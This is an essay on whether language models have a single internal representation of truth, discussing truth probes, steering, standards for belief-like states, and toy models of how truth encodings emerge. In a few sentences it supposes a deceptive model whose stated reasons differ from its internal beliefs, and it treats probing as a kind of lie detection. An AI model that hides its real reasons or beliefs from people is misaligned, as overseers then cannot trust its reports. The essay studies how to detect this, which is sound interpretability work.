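# Belief in language models without a single internal representation of truth

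## What it means to track truth with one mechanism or with many

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict how a passage continues by training on enormous quantities of text. They also get many facts right. A model trained only on text will complete "Tripoli is a city in" with "Libya", add two numbers, and reject the claim that hyenas live in fresh water. Some philosophers and computer scientists explain this success partly by supposing that models have something like beliefs, and they have looked for those beliefs in the numbers a model computes. Much of this work has searched for a single internal mark that is present whenever the model treats a claim as true, whatever the claim is about.

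A language model may have no single internal representation of truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. While defending one of them, Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track truth in a "more elaborate and piecemeal way". They write that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They discuss this possibility in only two sentences. Whether real models work this way is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer without a clearer idea of what "piecemeal" could mean.

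### How a model computes and how researchers read it

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of stages called layers. LLaMA 30b, which Meta released in 2023, has 60 layers. At each layer, the model computes a new list for every token from that token's current list and the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. In "Tripoli is a city in Libya", the activation at "Libya" can therefore contain information about whether the whole claim is true, but the activation at "Tripoli" can't depend on which country the sentence goes on to name. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

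The rules for this recomputing are stored in the weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This procedure does not reward truth as such. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list honesty among the norms that fine-tuning favours, so this stage may reward accuracy more directly.

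Anyone with access to the model can read off every activation, but the numbers come without labels. Hence the probe, a small separate classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. In an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure for truth. A researcher collects statements whose truth value is known ("The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion", "Rome is the name of a country"), runs each one through the model, copies out the activation at the last token from a late layer, and trains the probe to sort the true from the false. The probe never sees the sentence. In the simplest case it computes

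p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of numbers that the probe has learned, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w picks out a line through the space of possible activations. If true statements fall toward one end of that line and false ones toward the other, the line is a truth direction. The rule for turning the activation into a verdict, here "call it true if p is above one half", is a decoding scheme.

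A probe that works shows that the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a stock forecaster who does very well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. All her information comes from him, but her forecasts are not his opinions and he does not trade on them. To find out whether a model relies on what a probe detects, researchers intervene on the activations. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction w to the activation x, giving x + αw, then run the remaining layers and observe the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false end. If the model then recommends a newspaper for the rain instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the direction.

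### Truth tracking

Here, a system tracks truth when its outputs or internal states vary with whether claims are true, across a range of cases and not by luck. A program that always answers "true" scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, but it does not track truth because its answer never changes.

The words "not by luck" matter because researchers can only test a model on statements they can label with confidence, and many other properties coincide with truth on those statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including being both true and easy to verify online, and being either true or believed by most Westerners. A system that responded to one of these properties would look exactly like one that tracked truth until someone tested it on a claim where that property and truth differ.

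Philosophers associate the word "tracking" with Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* gives thirteen counterexamples to that theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge*, most epistemologists now reject the requirement that she would not believe it if it were false. The looser sense used here avoids most of these objections because it does not define knowledge or assume that the system has beliefs. Nozick also holds the claim fixed and asks what the person would believe in a world where it is false, whereas a researcher with a set of test statements keeps the world fixed and varies the claims.

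### Where a fact sits and how it counts as a fact

Where a model stores what it has learned is a separate question from whether it has a single way of taking things to be true. Evidence that storage is scattered doesn't bear directly on the second question, because it concerns the content the model has learned rather than the model's attitude of taking that content to be true.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. That something is a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses, and people can take other attitudes to the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years; someone else may believe it, or dread it. The proposition is the content of the state, and the doubting or believing is the attitude.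 Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both. A system that believes an earthquake has happened may represent the same proposition as a system whose goal is an earthquake, so we need to know their attitudes to tell them apart.

Belief can be unified even if its contents are stored across a network. Neural networks typically spread what they represent over many units. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode its standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep, in its weights, and its currently active beliefs in its activations. If a model uses different weights to supply the location of Tripoli and the sum of 17 and 25, that doesn't show whether it has one kind of believing or several.

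The open question is whether belief has a common format. Philosophers who think of beliefs as internal representations sometimes say that to believe a proposition is to have a representation of it in a "belief box", which is shorthand for a state that makes it available for inference and planning. Something has to separate the sentences a system accepts from those it can merely produce, and a language model can produce many that it should not accept. For example, it will complete "The flat-earther insisted that the earth is" with "flat". *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws a similar line between a model that has information stored somewhere in its internal states and a model some of whose internal states are beliefs.

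### Two systems with the same answers

Imagine two systems that take the same true-or-false test on cities, sums and animals.

System A uses one flag to mark every claim as true or false. It sets the flag to 1 for "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "17 + 25 = 42", and to 0 for "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". It then uses the flag in whatever it does next.

System B, which has no flag, checks claims about cities against a table, works out sums digit by digit with carrying, and judges claims about animals by comparing the animals to cases it knows. It rejects the claim that hyenas live in fresh water, for example, because hyenas resemble other animals that live on dry land. The two systems give the same answer to every question on the test.

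System A does not need a single method for finding out what is true. It could use the same table, digit rule and similarity judgement as System B, but in System A the results all arrive in one form that the rest of the system can use. Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, is close to an example. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations, yet Millière and Buckner report that later work found it computes the board through a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Board states are not truth values, but the case shows that many mechanisms can produce results in one readable format, so counting mechanisms cannot settle whether truth tracking is piecemeal. Truth tracking is piecemeal, in the sense at issue here, when there are several mechanisms and no common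 internal marker of truth.

A researcher could also mistake System B for System A. System B's procedures all end in "true" or "false", so close enough to the output it also has a signal that every subject shares. Someone who probed its last stage during the test might find a direction that works for cities, sums and animals. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an internal representation of truth as a tag that the model combines with other information to work out what to output. By that description, the tag has to do more than encode the answer when someone asks whether a statement is true. It should also be present when the model gives advice or draws an inference.

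The two systems behave differently outside the test. A probe trained to read System A's flag on claims about cities would also work on claims about animals, but a probe trained on System B's table lookup would not. Flipping the flag would corrupt System A's handling of any subject, whereas damaging System B's table would not affect its arithmetic. System B also has more difficulty with compound claims. To judge "Tripoli is in Libya and 17 + 25 = 42", System A can combine two settings of the same flag, but System B needs some further mechanism to combine a table match with the result of a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, a creature with one detector for P and a separate one for "P and Q", whose states have nothing in common except what they indicate. Each new belief would be an entirely new state. System B is better off because its digit rule can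 handle sums it has not been given before.

Experiments on real models give some reason not to assume that the same output comes from the same internal state. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models reached the same prediction by different routes, for instance by reading a record of outcomes or through steering, and the resulting states differed in how much new evidence it took to shift them. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new observations undid a steered prediction, but a neutral passage of the same length did not.

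### Four grades of disunity

Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to fall somewhere between having a single truth direction for every sentence and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Truth tracking can lack unity in at least four ways, and evidence for a mild form does not support a severe one.

In the mildest case, the model marks claims as true or false in every subject but uses different directions to do so, so that w for cities is not w for animals. If the two directions are at right angles, a probe trained on cities will typically do no better than chance on animals. If they are opposite, the probe will label true claims about animals false and false ones true, and Herrmann and Levinstein count even that reversal as a different decoding scheme. A model can also have shared and separate directions at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026)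 extracted some directions that were accurate across all the domains it covered and others that worked in one domain and fell toward chance elsewhere.

Truth markers may also appear at one layer or token for some claims and at another for the rest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example. A probe trained on plain factual statements classified them almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it classified the negated versions almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, a probe with the same training generalised well to negations. Someone who looked only at layer 6 would have reported two incompatible truth markers. How much this disunity matters depends on whether it is predictable. A model may well have to judge A and judge B before it can judge "A and B", and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a method that specified where to look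 for each type of sentence could still count as highly uniform.

A deeper split would be between producing a claim and assessing it. One mechanism would write "Libya" after "Tripoli is a city in", and another would answer when a user asks whether Tripoli is in Libya. The assessing mechanism could mark truth the same way for all subjects, yet that marker might have no effect when the model is simply writing. Probes that Collin Burns and colleagues trained without truth labels in 2022 hint at some gap of this kind. Levinstein and Herrmann report that these probes tended to classify statements slightly more accurately than the models did when asked outright. But the margin was small, and a probe can beat a model's answers by using information that the model never uses.

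At the far end, a model has no internal marker of truth. To complete "Tripoli is a city in", it needs only an association that makes "Libya" probable after those words, and because most people who write about Tripoli know where it is, the association will tend to be right. The output varies with the facts even though no internal state represents whether the sentence is true. Saying that a model lacks such a marker is a weaker claim than the computer scientist Murray Shanahan made in 2022, when he wrote that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth". Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about firms, and that sensitivity to truth might likewise help a model predict text. A model without any marker could have that sensitivity, but whether it would have beliefs depends on which theory of belief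 one accepts.

Probing can give similar results for the mildest and the most severe of these conditions. System B's table lookup produces a signal for "match", its digit rule produces a signal for "no difference", and its comparison of animals produces a score for closeness. Each signal coincides with truth within its own subject, so a researcher who trained one probe per subject would find three directions that separate true statements from false ones very well, even though the system has no representation of truth.

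## The standards for a belief-like representation and the case for uniformity

System A's flag marks truth because its designer built it to. A researcher studying a trained model has only a candidate, such as a direction found with a probe, and needs grounds for treating it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They chose these to pick out states that both function as beliefs inside the model and can be found and read by an observer.

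### The four standards

Accuracy requires a decoding scheme's verdicts to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. A scheme that labels "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Penguins can fly" false does well by this standard. If true beliefs are part of why models succeed, the states we identify as beliefs should be largely true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring reasonable verdicts instead of true ones, since a model trained only on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

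A coherent scheme should give consistent verdicts. If it labels "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also label "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also handle compound sentences, so if it can label "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to label the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence alone is a weak standard, because a scheme that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would be just as consistent as one that tracked what is actually true.

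Uniformity is the requirement that one decoding scheme work across subjects. A scheme that works for claims about the relative size of numbers but not for claims about the locations of cities does not meet this requirement.

Use means that, when working out what to write, the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a shopper who wants to save money has found two similar record players, one for $50 and one for $75. A researcher pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" toward the false end. If the model then recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, it was probably using that state. A probe's accuracy cannot replace this test, because accuracy alone does not show which direction the model uses, if any. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy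 while picking out different directions.

Use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If a researcher edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". But the effect of editing a belief depends on the rest of the model's internal state. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but they would write different things.

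All four standards come in degrees. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein say only that the better a state meets the standards, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They don't say how to weigh the standards against each other, so it is unclear how to judge a state that does well on three but badly on uniformity. Test results also vary across the standards. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four to several models and found strong accuracy in the large ones, reliable effects from steering, and moderate coherence. They also found truth directions that were consistent across subjects after training on diverse data.

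### Harding's conditions and an objection

An earlier set of conditions, from *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), covers any property of a model's input, such as whether a word is a noun. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher alters the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether BERT's judgement of the sentence improves.

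Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions correspond to Harding's information and use conditions. They regard her misrepresentation condition as redundant, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence and uniformity conditions have no general counterpart among Harding's. A truth marker carries as much information when its sign is reversed, since a probe can learn the reversal. If the sign is reversed only for some subjects, the marker still carries the information but is no longer uniform.

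The four standards may also be too permissive. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a state could meet all of them and be an acceptance instead of a belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, as a defence lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Acceptances guide output, occur in every subject and are fairly coherent. Philosophers distinguish them from beliefs by checking whether a state changes with the practical stakes or with the evidence. Uniformity does not test for this because it compares subjects, not circumstances. A single scheme could read cities, sums and animals equally well, even though the state it reads might change with the stakes.

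### Why one scheme for every subject

Researchers can train and check a probe only on claims whose truth they know. That excludes "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", "String theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity" and most claims about the future, though an observer would often most like to know what a model believes about such subjects. If the model represents truth the same way everywhere, a probe trained on capital cities will also work on economics. Herrmann and Levinstein have practical uses in mind, such as letting a company that uses a model to interview job applicants check that the reasons the model gives for rejecting someone are its actual reasons.

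This argument has a gap. No one can check the probe on economics the way they checked it on capitals, so its reliability there is an extrapolation. The other standards offer partial checks that don't require knowing who is right about Keynes. An observer can test whether the probe assigns opposite labels to the claim about Keynes and its negation, and whether steering changes the model's policy advice. Success on many dissimilar subjects makes the extrapolation safer. But a model could have one marker for settled facts and another for open questions, and a test set of only settled facts would not reveal the difference.

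Herrmann and Levinstein call the other reason for uniformity pragmatic. Saying that a model has a representation of truth is of little use if an observer cannot predict where to look for the truth value the model assigns to each new sentence, even if the model as a whole tracks truth. They add that this standard, more than the others, could change as methods improve. One method must always work across subjects, but what counts as one method depends on the tools available. With simple probes, it means a single direction at a single layer. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many components of which only a few are active at once, might permit a more elaborate method. A model could therefore go from low to high uniformity without any change to its weights, because researchers had worked out how to read it.

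### Flipped directions and scattered layers

Herrmann and Levinstein count a flipped direction as a different decoding scheme. The distinction matters, though it may seem strict because an observer only has to change a sign. Suppose w · x is positive for true claims about cities and negative for true claims about animals. When the observer turns to economics, she won't know which sign indicates a true claim.

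They are more lenient about layers, provided that a rule determines which layer to read. They cite a finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that probes work better at later layers as sentences become more logically complex. For example, a precise rule might be to read a claim with n uses of "and" or "or" at layer 10 + 2n. This rule would cover sentences on every subject, because anyone can count the connectives without knowing whether the sentence is true.

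The important difference between these cases is whether a rule extends to sentences no one has tested, regardless of whether it concerns signs or layers. If the sign flipped exactly when a sentence contained the word "not", an observer could correct for it, so by the reasoning about layers that model should count as uniform too. If verdicts on cities were represented at layer 12 and verdicts on animals at layer 20 for no discernible reason, the model would be no more uniform than one whose sign flips with the subject.

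### How complex a scheme may be

A rule that says where to look can also be a list. For System B, with its separate procedures for cities, sums and animals, an observer could write

p = σ(w_s · x + b_s)

where s is the subject and each subject has its own direction and constant. Activations usually contain enough information to tell cities from sums, so a small neural network could learn to identify the subject and apply the right entry. The result would be a single function from activations to verdicts. If that counts as one scheme, then any collection of separate mechanisms is uniform, and the standard excludes nothing.

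A powerful enough decoder need not rely on the model's judgements. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of a code that assigns every sentence its own whole number. Because the number identifies the sentence, the code has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do. A decoder that contained an encyclopaedia could turn each number back into its sentence and look up the facts, so its verdicts would be accurate in every subject, even though the decoder would be making all the judgements itself.

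Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this danger in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. The random tags have no relation to the language, so a probe can only memorise them. A linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each tag, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with one intermediate layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The more complex probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but over 21 points better on the random one, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

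Adding the use standard does not solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers test claims that a network implements a given algorithm. They specify a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, change a variable through the map, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can pass this test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs. It also reports scores of 100% on this kind of test for language models whose weights were still random. Systems A and B give the same answers by stipulation. If System B were a neural network that met the proof's assumptions, researchers could therefore use a sufficiently complex map to locate System A's flag in it, and changing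 the flag through that map would affect System B's output as if the flag were real.

The obvious remedy, allowing only one line in activation space, would exclude some systems that ought to pass. A system might mark truth with two numbers that have the same sign when a claim is true and opposite signs when it is false. No straight line separates the true cases from the false ones, but the sign of the two numbers' product does so in every subject. If the system relied on this code in all its advice and inference, it would be as unified as System A. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the failure of a linear probe may show only that such a probe cannot recover the structure. Mallory argues more generally, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, that a single network may contain several formats of representation.

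The one-line rule can also pass a system that ought to fail. Suppose that System B's signals for cities, sums and animals lie along three directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, all at right angles to one another, and that claims about each subject vary only along their own direction. Then the single direction

w = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

separates true from false in all three subjects, because for any given claim two of the three terms contribute nothing. A researcher who trained one linear probe on a mixture of subjects could find w and announce a unified truth representation in a system that has none. If she left sums out of the training data, she would find u₁ + u₂ instead, and it would do no better than chance on sums. So when a probe succeeds after training on diverse data, as in Mendozza and Søgaard's study, the result that bears on uniformity is its accuracy on a subject that the training data did not include.

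This suggests a limit on complexity that would keep the standard informative. The observer must fix the scheme before she sees labelled claims from a new subject, and the scheme must not need a new entry for each subject she adds. The rules about connectives and about multiplying two numbers meet both conditions. The list for System B fails because it would need a new entry for chemistry.

A scheme might work on new subjects only because its decoder contains an encyclopaedia, so the limit needs a second part. Harding proposes that a probe should plausibly approximate how the model's later layers read the activation. If those layers can only apply a linear function, for instance, the probe should be linear too. Among the probes that succeed, she would keep the simplest. This proposal rules out the encyclopaedia, unless the later layers contain one. It also counts against System B's list, since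 no later part of System B picks an entry by subject and passes on a common verdict for advice or inference.

None of this sets an exact cutoff. Harding leaves open which probes are plausible stand-ins, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy once non-linear maps are allowed. But uniformity comes in degrees, so researchers could report accuracy on unseen subjects for schemes of increasing complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to account for both. It measures how compactly someone could transmit the labels given the activations, which penalizes a probe for its complexity as well as its mistakes.

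A researcher could also adapt Hewitt and Liang's control by swapping "true" and "false" in a random half of the training subjects and retraining the probe. If the probe learns the swapped labels as easily as the real ones, either it is too powerful or the model has separate markers for separate subjects. In both cases, its success on the real labels would not be evidence of a common marker.

### The standards applied to Systems A and B

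Under this limit, the two systems clearly differ. System B's candidates for a belief-like representation are the signals inside its separate procedures and the shared signal just before it answers "true" or "false".

| Standard | System A's flag | System B's signal for each subject | System B's signal just before it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | High within its own subject | High |
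| Coherence | High, including claims that combine subjects | Limited to one subject at a time | Depends on an extra mechanism for compound claims |
| Uniformity | High | Low | High on true-or-false questions |
| Use | High | High within its own subject | Low outside true-or-false questions |

The signal in the last column would score well in a study limited to true-or-false questions, and steering it would change the answers. But it is absent when System B recommends a route to Tripoli or adds up a bill, so no single state in System B scores well on all four standards.

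### Having beliefs and having beliefs that someone can measure

Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a piecemeal truth tracker has beliefs in some sense. This seems to conflict with another passage in the same paper, where they write that if models have no representation that satisfies the standards, describing them as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. They repeat this in their conclusion but add that attributing belief might only be "significantly less helpful".

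These claims are compatible. Whether a system has beliefs depends on the system, while the usefulness of attributing beliefs to it depends partly on the observer's tools. Similarly, a person has a blood pressure even if nobody can measure it. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation of truth, so a system that fails their standards could still have beliefs.

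Separating the two questions makes a negative verdict ambiguous, though, because the standards partly concern what observers can read. The model might have no beliefs, or it might have beliefs in a form that current methods can't decode. Someone trying to catch a model in a lie would need to know which, because better tools would help only in the second case.

The compatibility also depends on a premise about behavioural evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that people usefully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could look inside a brain. But they argue that language models give much less behavioural evidence than people do, since models cannot collect on a bet, have no bodies and do not plan for the long term. The point about planning has become dated since 2024, because developers now build agents in which a model plans and carries out long tasks with software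 tools. An observer can learn more from what these agents do than from isolated answers. Friedman and Duede want interpretability research to start from behaviour across many contexts, partly because they doubt that probes could detect beliefs that vary with context. If that approach works, observers might be able to measure a piecemeal tracker's beliefs without a single scheme for reading its activations.

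System B's internal table signal is accurate about cities and guides how it handles questions about them. An observer who had learned to read that signal could say where System B takes Tripoli to be and predict what it would tell a traveller. She could not use the same method to find out what it takes to be true of Keynes. It is therefore fair to call attributing belief to System B "significantly less helpful", but calling it useless would suit a system with no readable signal in any subject.

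## Theoretical reasons to expect one mechanism or several

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and System A and System B would both do that well. This leaves open what kind of truth tracking, if any, the training should produce. Some critics have argued that it should produce none.

### The objection from next-token prediction

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares three prompts. A model will complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a reader, the first completion states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about a novel, and the third is only part of a rhyme. In all three cases, the model produces words that are likely to come next. Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi"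 is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle twinkle" would mean knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does. If someone said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, we would take it as a figure of speech. Emily Bender and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning", in a passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote.

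Shanahan has since qualified his position. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he meant to dismiss models as mere next-token predictors. His point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as a system gains ways of finding things out, such as a camera or the ability to retrieve web pages. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, describes current models as "surely more than" stochastic parrots. But his clarification does not address his separate claim that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

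The comparison with an encyclopedia does not support that claim. An encyclopedia tracks truth in the sense used here, because its editors check its statements about borders against the actual borders. But it has no way to process a sentence it does not already contain. If a reader writes "Burundi is north of Rwanda" in the margin, nothing else in the book changes. A language model that receives the same sentence computes new activations and new probabilities for the next word, and both could depend on whether the sentence is true.

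### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the objection confuses a goal with the means to it. Their example of the profit-seeking investor illustrates a general feature of decision theory. An agent who maximises expected utility picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability she gives to each state of the world s, and U(a, s) is how much she would value the result of a in that state. She wants only the utility, but she cannot work out which action to take without the probabilities. A model that "wants" only to predict text may be in a similar position. Take the passage "The pupil wrote that 17 + 25 = 43. The teacher marked this answer". The next word is probably "wrong", and a model that can tell that the sum is wrong will predict it better.

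This is a good reason to expect some truth tracking, but it leaves open whether a single mechanism does all of it. An investor who owns shares in airlines and banks could judge both by one method or use a separate method for each, and she would make the same profits if the judgements were the same. Likewise, Systems A and B would predict a true-or-false test equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that it is a "live hypothesis" that models represent whether certain sentences are true.

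Training a model to predict text does not always make it favor the truth, either. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then took the total probability that a model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any of these sizes.

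A model trained only to predict may learn a systematic falsehood as readily as a truth. Krestnikov's models were tiny by current standards, and one false rule of a different design did lose out to the correct answers. The result still suggests that prediction favours truth only where truth makes text more predictable, which it may do in some subjects but not others.

### When forming beliefs pays

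Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that language models must have beliefs. They cite theoretical models by Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Rory Smead of when an agent does better to learn about its surroundings and act on what it learns, and when it does better not to. In some settings, selection permits beliefs but does not favour accurate ones. Smead, for example, describes strategic interactions in which misperceiving the payoffs is an advantage. In other settings, selection favours having no beliefs because a fixed response does better.

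An invented example shows the trade-off. An animal gains 10 units of energy from an edible berry, loses 10 from a poisonous one, and gains nothing from a berry it leaves. It can inspect each berry first, at a cost of 1, and eat only those that seem edible. Inspection gives the right verdict nine times in ten. If a share q of the berries is poisonous, the average payoffs per berry are

eat everything: 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

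inspect: 9(1 − q) − q − 1 = 8 − 10q

| Share of poisonous berries | Eat everything | Eat nothing | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | −8 | 0 | −1 |

Inspection is the best policy only when between 20% and 80% of the berries are poisonous. When 5% are poisonous, an animal that acted on its inspections would do worse than one that ate every berry. This would be true even if inspection took no effort, because the inspecting animal would reject a tenth of the good berries.

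Judging whether a claim is true helps predict some text more than other text. After "Tripoli is a city in", a fixed association with "Libya" predicts the next word about as well as any judgement could. But the text that follows a pupil's sum depends on whether the sum is right, so judging the sum helps predict that text. Since a language model trains on both kinds of text, it might judge claims in some subjects and rely on associations in others.

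The example can also show when to expect one mechanism rather than several. Suppose the animal eats mushrooms too, and could inspect them either with the sense it uses for berries or with a separate one. If both options are equally accurate and require equal resources, selection favours neither. A shared sense would have an advantage only if a second one took substantial resources to develop, or if practice with berries improved the animal's judgement of mushrooms.

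### A small model that learns a truth code

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of how prediction might produce a truth direction. The paper proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

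They built a miniature version of this situation. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One might stand for "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The first pair is thus a clue to whether the second will be true. When there are very many possible attributes, a model that knows which kind of example it is reading reduces its average error on the last token by

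H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. This comes to one bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The model has a single layer. An attention head, the component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, mixes the activations, and a normalisation step then rescales the result to a standard length. In the simplest version, which keeps everything fixed except one matrix of weights, the truth code forms in stages:

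1. The model memorises the facts. The subject "capital of France" comes to add a component for "Paris" to the activation.
2. Each subject also comes to subtract a component for itself, and each attribute comes to do the reverse of its subject. "Paris" now subtracts a component for "Paris" and adds one for "capital of France".
3. If the first pair is correct, these contributions wholly or partly cancel. If the text gives "Rome" instead, they don't, so the activation is longer.
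4. Normalisation shrinks long activations more than short ones, including the part that predicts the second attribute.

Suppose that the part of the activation predicting the second attribute has length 1 before the final normalisation step. After a true pair that cancels completely, normalisation leaves this length unchanged. After a false pair that leaves a remainder of length 2 at right angles to the predictive part, the whole activation has length √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, and normalisation reduces the predictive part to about 0.45. The model therefore predicts the second attribute with more confidence after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this construction normalisation also creates a truth direction at the first attribute, and that without normalisation no line would separate the true examples from the false ones there.

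They then trained all the parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with 99% true examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth code appeared abruptly, and only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability after a false first pair. It was using the code to predict falsehoods better, which shows that a model can rely on a truth marker without becoming more truthful. "Truth" here means only whichever attribute usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so a corpus that mostly paired the capital of France with Rome would lead the model to mark "Rome" as true.

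Evidence from Llama-3-8B, a full-size model from Meta, is suggestive. The correct answer to a prompt was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers, and steering toward the true end tended to make the correct answer more probable again. All these tests used sentences about which language a person speaks. Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that real models use the same mechanism as their small model, which they describe as a proof of concept.

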